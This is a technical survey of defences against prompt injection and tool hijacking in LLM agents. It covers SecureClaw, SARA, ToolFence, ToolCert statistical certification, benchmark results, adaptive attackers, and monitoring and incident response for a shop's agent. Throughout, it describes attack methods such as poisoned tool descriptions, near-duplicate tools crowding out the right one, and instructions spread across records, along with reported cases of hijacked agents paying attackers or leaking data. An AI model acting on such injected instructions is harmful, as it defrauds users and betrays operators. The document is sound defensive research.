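An approved call can still change before it runs, and an agent that has read private data can leak it without calling a forbidden tool. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses both problems. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the original and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. To email the invoice, the agent proposes a call containing the reference number. The policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice. A separate executor recomputes a cryptographic code for the request, confirms that it matches the approval, and only then retrieves and sends the invoice. If the recipient has changed since the approval,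 the codes differ and the call fails.

With GPT-4o-mini, none of 2,000 attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded, and the agent completed 88.9% of its tasks. On AgentDojo, 4 of 629 attacks succeeded (0.64%), and the agent completed 56.6% of tasks under attack. On AgentLeak, which tests for leaks of private data, the agent leaked data in 16 of 496 attacked cases (3.23%) and completed 74.6% of tasks. With a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, no attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded, and the agent completed 83.6% of tasks. Without the defense, 64.6% of attacks on that model succeeded, and it completed 13.8% of tasks. The Agent Security Bench figures aren't comparable with ToolFence's because the two teams used different attacks from the benchmark.

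All four attacks that succeeded against SecureClaw on AgentDojo used actions that its policy allowed. In three, the attacker had chosen the recipient or account, and in the fourth the agent changed the wrong object. SecureClaw ensures that the approved call is the one that runs, but it takes its rules from a configured policy, not from the user's request. Permissions like ToolFence's could supply the missing limits.

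The reference numbers protect only the fields that the gateway recognises as private. In a separate test on AgentLeak, Ma and Schmid made the gateway miss 1% of private fields at random, and 3.6% of attacked cases leaked a protected value. When it missed 20%, 17.1% of attacked cases did. The agent still completed at least 81% of tasks, so nobody would have noticed the leaks by looking at how well it worked. Marking too many fields as private did little harm, so it is a better mistake than marking too few.

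### Inducing an action and authorising it

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes inducing an action from authorising it, because a good agent often has to act on what it reads. If a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to Alice, the agent must search for the file and use the file number it finds. The same search result might also contain a request to copy the report to a stranger. Both pieces of text influence the agent's next call, but only the file number helps to carry out the user's request.

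Its system, SARA, first turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, the objects and people they may involve, and any values the user gave. A model then reads each tool output without seeing the user's goal and records any action the text would prompt, along with the argument values it suggests. This record doesn't label the text as malicious. Once such text has appeared, every call with a real side effect needs support on three points:

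- The contract has to cover the action and its target.
- Earlier permitted calls must have produced the data that the call depends on.
- Each argument must come from the user, from one of those earlier calls, or from a harmless default.

To prevent laundering, there is also a rule that if an address first appeared as part of a suggested action, only the user's request can make it acceptable, even if the address appears again in a later tool result.

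The study tested SARA on AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (2026). AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and nearly all defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled on it. The table again gives attack success first and task completion without an attack second.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.8% / 72.5% | 0.11% / 40.9% | 0.06% / 66.7% |
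| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.1% / 65.0% | 0.12% / 25.3% | 0.17% / 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.3% / 87.7% | 0.28% / 71.7% | 0.62% / 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.9% / 79.0% | 0.21% / 49.4% | 0.63% / 67.1% |

CaMeL lowered task completion on AgentDojo by 32 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini but only 16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The size of the drop seems to depend heavily on how well the model writes plans, and may well be smaller with the models of late 2026. SARA caused a smaller but not trivial drop of 6 to 12 points, and roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

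### When the model misreads the request

All of these designs depend on correctly written permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed papers on enforcing access rules and found that every one assumed a trustworthy author had already written a correct policy. That assumption is harder to justify when a language model writes the policy.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) identified four recurring mistakes in rules that models write. In one, a model turns "the assigned nurse" into a rule that admits every nurse. In another, a rule meant to forbid an action runs without errors but forbids nothing. When a model wrote each policy in one attempt, 62.5% of the policies that should have refused something were wrong. These were general access rules, so the error rate may not apply to task permissions,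 but the same mistakes could occur. For example, a model might turn "refund Ms Okafor's last order" into permission to refund any of her orders.

ToolFence requires the model to quote words from the request to support any permission to change something, and code checks that the request contains those words. This stops the model from inventing a permission but not from misunderstanding the words. *Trident* (2026) also has an administrator write templates in advance, each with a spending cap and a limit on where its values may come from. The model can choose a template and narrow it, for example by lowering the cap when the user writes "at most $2,500", but it can't write a new template or widen an old one. This seems the better design for the shop, because its privileged operations need only a few templates and a misreading can do no more damage than the template allows.

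Permissions based on the user's request don't help if the request itself contains the attacker's text. In one test, the ToolFence monitor allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls and every legitimate one. All five came from a single banking task, in which the request gave the attacker's account as that of the user's "new landlord". Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation, because the monitor can't distinguish a value the user chose from one that someone tricked them into giving. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of a similar case, in which a user copies text from an attacker's website into their prompt.

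*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes injections that cross from one agent to another. When one agent gives work to another, the second agent should get its permissions from the original user's request. If it derives them from the first agent's message, an attacker who influenced that message can influence the permissions too.

### When the task is open-ended

Some requests leave the agent to find out what it should do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo by how much the user specified. A request to change an address is fully specified if the user types out the new one. A request to pay the bill in a file names the action, but the agent has to get the amount and payee from the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the action open, so anyone who can edit the list can choose it. A standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent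 succeeded on 87.5% of tasks that left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups.

Three of the tested defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% in every group, even when a program adapted the attack to the defence. On many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT did this by allowing only read-only tools, which is safe but may leave the agent unable to do what the user wanted. DRIFT lowered ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

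Designers usually let an agent's permissions grow during the task, under supervision. In *Trident*, a template can leave a value to be filled in later, such as a payee named only in an email, and adding a permission requires a checked amendment that the user confirms. ToolFence relies on its judge to approve permissions, and Li and colleagues report that the judge sometimes approved ones that were too broad. On AgentLAB, where ToolFence's attack success rate was 29.4%, attackers spread their instructions across several records until the harmful action looked like a necessary step.

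Training can reduce the number of excessive calls that reach these checks. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small Qwen3.5 model to use only the authority a task needed. Errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. They still recommend permission checks and isolated environments.

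If the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do list says, a permission derived from that request can't separate the user's own items from an attacker's. The study behind SARA excludes this case from its claims. The agent can instead read the list and propose the actions, and the user can then turn each one into a specific request. This makes delegating less convenient, but the tradeoff is reasonable when an action could move money.

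### When the chosen tool is dishonest

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent picks an outside publisher's parcel-tracking tool. The task needs such a tool, and the tracking number comes from the customer's own order, so every check on the task permission passes. The publisher can still sell the number or return a false delivery date, which the agent will report to the customer.

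The designs above do not solve this problem. Fan and colleagues exclude attacks on tool selection and harmful text in fields that may contain outside content from PACT's guarantees. With ToolFence, poisoned descriptions in MCPTox seldom led to unauthorised actions, but a dishonest tool on its reviewed list still receives whatever the task permits. SecureClaw's reference numbers hide an invoice from the agent, but the executor must still give the real invoice to an approved recipient.

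A task permission cannot fix this, because it describes what the user wants done, and the user did want the parcel tracked. The shop has to vet the publisher before admitting the tool. The permission can still limit the loss by allowing only one lookup with one tracking number, so that a dishonest publisher learns about one parcel instead of a whole account.

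## Testing and monitoring tool selection

Any of these controls can fail without anyone noticing. A catalogue update might push `lookup_order` out of the search results, or exaggerated tool descriptions might influence a new model when they didn't influence the old one, and most customers would still get their answers. Developers can find such failures by testing each stage before release and logging the same stages in production.

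### Scoring each stage

A test case for the shop's agent needs a request, a signed-in user, the acceptable tools, the right arguments, and the state of the shop's records afterwards. Testers can then score five things:

- whether the search returned an acceptable tool
- whether the model selected it
- whether the arguments were right
- whether the policy engine refused unauthorised calls
- whether the agent finished the task.

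A single end-to-end score can hide a failure in one stage. Suppose the shop replaces its language model and embedding model in one update, and someone makes a mistake in a permission rule at the same time. In this invented example, each row down to "Task finished" counts only the requests that passed the row above.

| Stage | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned the right tool | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 880 of 1,000 (88%) |
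| Model selected it | 931 of 980 (95%) | 871 of 880 (99%) |
| Arguments were right | 847 of 931 (91%) | 845 of 871 (97%) |
| Task finished | 830 of 847 (98%) | 828 of 845 (98%) |
| End-to-end score | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Policy engine refused unauthorised calls | 200 of 200 | 188 of 200 |

The end-to-end score hardly changes, because the better language model makes up for the worse search. But the right tool is now missing from the model's list for 120 requests instead of 20. The faulty permission rule doesn't affect the score, since ordinary requests never test it.

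Testers should send unauthorised calls directly to the policy engine. If they rely on the model to propose them, a cautious model may propose only two such calls in 200 tests, so even a policy engine with no rules would look nearly perfect. To test selection separately, they can add the right tool to any list of tools that lacks it.

For the last stage, the test should check the shop's records, because the agent's report may be wrong. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious server that reports success while giving an attacker remote access to the machine. The paper points out that a completed task can hide a harmful step, and that tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to security.

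Attack tests also need more than one measure of success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict measure, which counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments. If an agent tries to pay a thief but enters the wrong account number, the strict measure misses the attempt, though the agent's operator should still know about it.

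### ToolCert

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) introduces LLMCert-T, originally called ToolCert, a statistical test of tool selection against an adaptive attacker.

Each trial starts with a request and a catalogue of 300 tools. In each of ten rounds, a language model playing the attacker adds five tools, which replace its previous five. The search returns ten tools, the model under test picks one, and the attacker learns which. The trial counts as a success only if the choice is right in every round:

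$$Z=\prod_{r=1}^{10}J\big(q,t^{(r)}\big)$$

Here $t^{(r)}$ is the tool chosen in round *r*, and $J$ is 1 if that tool suits the request $q$ and 0 otherwise. Another language model judges this, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 200.

After *n* trials with *S* successes, the method computes an upper bound $p_u$ on the true success rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{S}\binom{n}{j}p_u^{\,j}(1-p_u)^{n-j}=0.05$$

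If the true rate were above $p_u$, a result this poor would occur less than 5% of the time. Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each of five kinds of attack. The table gives the bounds for Llama 3.1 8B, with Gemma 3 4B as the attacker. The last column is for an attacker that had the same number of tries but wasn't shown which tools the model chose.

| The attacker adds | Bound with feedback | Bound without feedback |
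|---|---|---|
| Useless tools that look authoritative | 20% | 37% |
| Near-duplicates that crowd out the right tool | 20% | 24% |
| Tools that demand administrator rights | 65% | 79% |
| Tools with warnings that make the model refuse | 73% | 84% |
| Tools for a related but different task | 75% | 89% |

The other models tested were Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 14B. All four chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time without an attack, and their bounds for the two worst attacks also fell to about 20%.

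A single mistake in ten rounds fails the whole trial, so the 20% figure is easy to misread as per-round accuracy. A model with an independent 84% chance of choosing correctly in each round would pass all ten only 17% of the time. The one-round bounds, 50% for authoritative-looking tools and 55% for near-duplicates, are still low, but they are a fairer comparison with ordinary accuracy.

The test also separates failures in listing tools from failures in choosing among them. By the tenth round, near-duplicates had pushed every suitable tool off the list in 89% of trials. When Yeon and colleagues ensured that the list included a suitable tool, the bound for authoritative-looking tools rose only to 43%, so the model often chose badly even when it had a good option.

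The certificate applies to one catalogue, one search method, one model and one way of generating attacks. It covers the choice of a single tool, not the arguments passed to it or what the tool does when it runs. The models were small, and the only commercial one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was used just in a side test of whether attacks carry over between models.

An upper bound on accuracy can show that a system is unreliable, and it still holds against a stronger attacker, who could only lower accuracy further. To claim that a system is safe, developers need a lower bound, which earlier versions of ToolCert reported. For 180 successes in 1,000 trials, roughly the result under each of the two worst attacks, the lower bound is about 16%, but a stronger attacker could push the true rate below it.

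### How many tests are enough

Suppose the shop runs 300 independent attack trials and none of them hijacks the agent. If the true hijack rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no hijacks would be

$$0.99^{300}=0.049$$

If the true hijack rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no hijacks in 300 trials would be just under 5%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a hijack support a rate below about 3/*n*, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If one of the 300 trials ends in a hijack, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the shop would need 473 trials with only one hijack to get below 1%.

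The trials have to be independent. Rewording each of ten attacks thirty ways gives 300 tests, but if all the rewordings of an attack succeed or fail together, the shop effectively has only ten trials. Ten trials without a hijack support only the claim that the hijack rate is below 26%.

The result also applies only to attacks like those sampled. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that resisted 6,000 attacks. By the rule of thumb, that supports a success rate below 0.05% for similar attacks, but he notes that it doesn't guarantee the assistant would resist a more sophisticated one.

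Attackers can also try more than once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants got it to perform 13 of the 37 forbidden behaviours at least once. Contestants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and got it to perform all 37.

Test reports should therefore state how many attempts the attacker had. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The improvement is large, but the test covered prompt injection in general, not the choice between competing tools.

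### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks mostly measures whether it recognises those particular texts. Developers may also adjust the defence until it passes. But an attacker can reword a failed attack and try again.

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to compare fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to the defence. A program keeps a ranked list of the injections it has tried. A language model uses their results to infer what kind of defence the agent probably has and to write a new injection, which the program then tests on several user requests. The only feedback used is which attempts succeed. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

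Yeon and colleagues found the same weakness in tool search. Removing near-duplicates and look-alike letters raised the bound for crowded results from 20% to 45%, but it fell to 24% when the attacker knew about this defence.

Fixed attacks are useful for comparing two versions of an agent because both versions face the same test. Before release, developers should also test against an attacker that adapts, and report how many rounds the attacker had, how many tools it could publish, and what it could observe.

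Tests also have to place the attack where a real attacker would. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher rates for those arriving through tools. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved injections written for tool results into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, the moved injections succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for injections written for descriptions, so a developer who tested only the moved injections would have wrongly concluded that descriptions were safe.

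### What the public benchmarks exercise

The four best-known benchmarks give the model its tools directly, with no search step, so a good score can't show whether an attacker could push the right tool out of the search results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tools given to the model | Attack success without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Security Bench | 12 attacks through tool names, descriptions, arguments and results | The test's tools, listed in the prompt | GPT-5: 37.2%; Claude Sonnet 4: 52.5% |
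| MCPTox | Descriptions that make the model misuse other tools | One server's full list and a poisoned tool | Average of 20 model settings: 36.5%; Qwen3-max: 38.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | Attacks through prompts, tools and memory | Ordinary tools and, in tool attacks, a malicious one | GPT-5.6-Luna: 64.6% |
| AgentDojo | Instructions hidden in tool results | The ordinary tools of a simulated workplace | Qwen3-max: 21.2% |

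The Qwen3-max and GPT-5.6-Luna scores come from the ToolFence and SecureClaw tests in the previous section. The rates in different rows aren't comparable, because the attacks and the definitions of success differ.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran real tools through MCP in 2,000 cases and checked the agent's workspace for damage. Their retrieval injection attack hides instructions in a file the agent reads and, despite its name, doesn't involve tool search. For six of the 12 attack types, the model had no legitimate tool to choose instead.

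The averages can hide large differences between kinds of attack. Attacks that added an unnecessary argument succeeded against GPT-5 98.8% of the time, while those in which a tool's result impersonated the user succeeded only 0.3% of the time. The unnecessary argument asked only for the language model's name, which is a minor leak. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) recommends reporting each family of attacks separately, and its own results support this. Of the four models it tested, GPT-4.1-nano was the one against which poisoned tool descriptions succeeded least often (18.3%) and puppet attacks succeeded most often (40.7%).

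MCPTox has 1,348 test cases built on 45 real servers, which average about eight tools each. Its attacks never require the agent to call the poisoned tool, so MCPTox counts a call to that tool as a failed attack. These calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks, and an organization running the agent would consider them serious.

AgentDojo version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The benchmark measures how often an agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attack succeeds. An agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run, so a high completion rate under attack doesn't mean that the attacks failed.

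Scores can also depend on arbitrary tool names. Agent Security Bench includes a malicious tool called `DNSPoisoning`, a name that reveals its purpose. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave such tools neutral names without changing the harm. Attack success rose by 11.7 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and 13.2 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

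In MCPTox, where most names are neutral, threatening names lowered attack success by 11.0 points with GPT-5-mini. Harmless names of the same length and style lowered it by 8.5 points, so most of the drop was not due to the threat. Testers should run each attack under several names and report the range.

*COPEX* has more recent scores, from 25 attack types. The attacks' average success rate was 44.3% with Claude Opus 4.7, 67.5% with GPT-5.5 and 81.6% with Grok 4.3. The model can't see some of these attacks. One of them redirects the network connection to a different server. It succeeded with every model, so a developer can't fix it by choosing a better model.

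### What to log

The log should let an investigator reconstruct each stage of a request. An entry for the shop might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request and search text | The customer's question, and the model's query "parcel delivery status" |
| Retrieved tools and scores | `track_parcel` 0.84, `lookup_order` 0.81 and three others, each with its publisher and definition hash |
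| Chosen tool | `com.example.parcels/track_parcel` |
| Arguments and their sources | The tracking number, from the customer's order record |
| Policy decision | Allowed, with the name of the rule |
| Result | The tool's reply, and any change to the shop's records |
| Versions | Language model, embedding model, catalogue and permission rules |

The program should also record the scores of the next 20 or so tools, because an investigator can't otherwise tell whether `lookup_order` came sixth or 600th. It should list every tool description the model received, including descriptions of tools loaded by fixed rules, since the model may never call a poisoned tool.

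These logs contain customers' data, so the shop should restrict access and delete old entries. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the logs. They may also contain injected instructions, so a language model that helps review them shouldn't have any tools.

### Which changes should raise an alarm

**A tool's share of calls suddenly rises.** Suppose 400 customers a day ask about parcels, and one tool normally handles 5% of those requests, or 20 calls. The standard deviation from chance is $\sqrt{400\times0.05\times0.95}=4.4$ calls, so more than 33 calls in a day, about three standard deviations above the average, should prompt a review. A new tool has no history, so the shop can review any new tool that receives more than a tenth of one kind of request in its first week. The program should count each kind of request separately, because a malicious tool like ToolHijacker's targets one task and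 may barely change the total across all requests.

The shop can watch for shrinking margins between its own tool and the best outside tool, and between the best harmless tool and the best privileged one. It should track the lowest 5% of margins as well as the average, since an attack on one task may affect only a few requests.

**One publisher fills the results.** An outside publisher whose tools take up three of the five results for many requests is worth checking. An attacker can avoid this alarm by opening several accounts, so the program should also count how many results are tools added in the past month.

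Harmless events will also set off these alarms. A good new tool gains users quickly, and many people use the parcel tracker during a postal strike. The shop can choose its limits by replaying old logs and counting the false alarms. If it has a substitute for an outside tool, it can suspend the tool before investigating.

### What to retest after a change

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Language model, its settings or its prompt | Selection, arguments and every attack; also retrieval if the model writes the search text |
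| Embedding model or its compression | Retrieval, margins, score thresholds and caches, then selection from the new lists |
| A new tool or a changed description | Retrieval across the catalogue, and selection against the tool's closest competitors |
| A permission rule or credential | Every call that the policy engine should refuse |

Newer models aren't more resistant to every attack. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 called the malicious tool less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one attack based on the wording of tool descriptions (38%, down from 75%), but more often under another (50%, up from 30%). Changing a setting can matter just as much. In MCPTox, switching on reasoning raised the average attack success rate of Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%.

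A full test after every catalogue update would be slow. A ten-round ToolCert run takes about three and a half hours on four A100 GPUs. Yeon and colleagues suggest a cheap check first, which runs the same set of requests through the search before and after the update. It measures how often the right tool drops off the list and how much each list changes. If $A$ and $B$ are the old and new lists, the change is

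$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of five tools that share four differ by 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. If the average difference exceeds the developer's limit, the full test runs.

This check misses a change to a description that makes the model more likely to choose the tool but doesn't affect the tool's place in the search results. The selection test should therefore run whenever a tool's definition hash changes, even if the search results stay the same.

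### First steps after a suspected hijack

Suppose the alarm shows that a new parcel tool is taking most tracking requests, and a customer reports a refund they never asked for. The shop should act in this order:

1. **Stop further harm.** Block privileged calls at the policy engine and suspend the tool. End open conversations that have its description in context.
2. **Keep the evidence.** Save the logs, the tool's definition, the catalogue and any cached plans before anyone cleans up. Don't delete the tool's entry.
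3. **Replace exposed credentials.** Cancel every key and token that the agent or the tool could have read, including those that don't appear in a logged call.
4. **Find the stage that failed.** Replay the request on an isolated copy with fake data, once with the suspected tool and once without it. The log shows whether the right tool was missing from the results, the model passed it over, or an argument came from untrusted text. Run the replay several times, because the model may not make the same choice twice.
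5. **Look for other victims.** Search the logs for every conversation in which the model received the tool's description, whether or not it called the tool. Then search for the publisher's other tools and for the same payment recipients or web addresses.
6. **Repair the damage.** Reverse payments where possible, correct the records and tell the affected customers. The shop's lawyers should check whether it also has to notify a regulator.
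7. **Test before restoring service.** Add the attack and several variations to the test set, fix the stage that failed, and rerun the tests for every stage. Turn on lookups first and refunds last.
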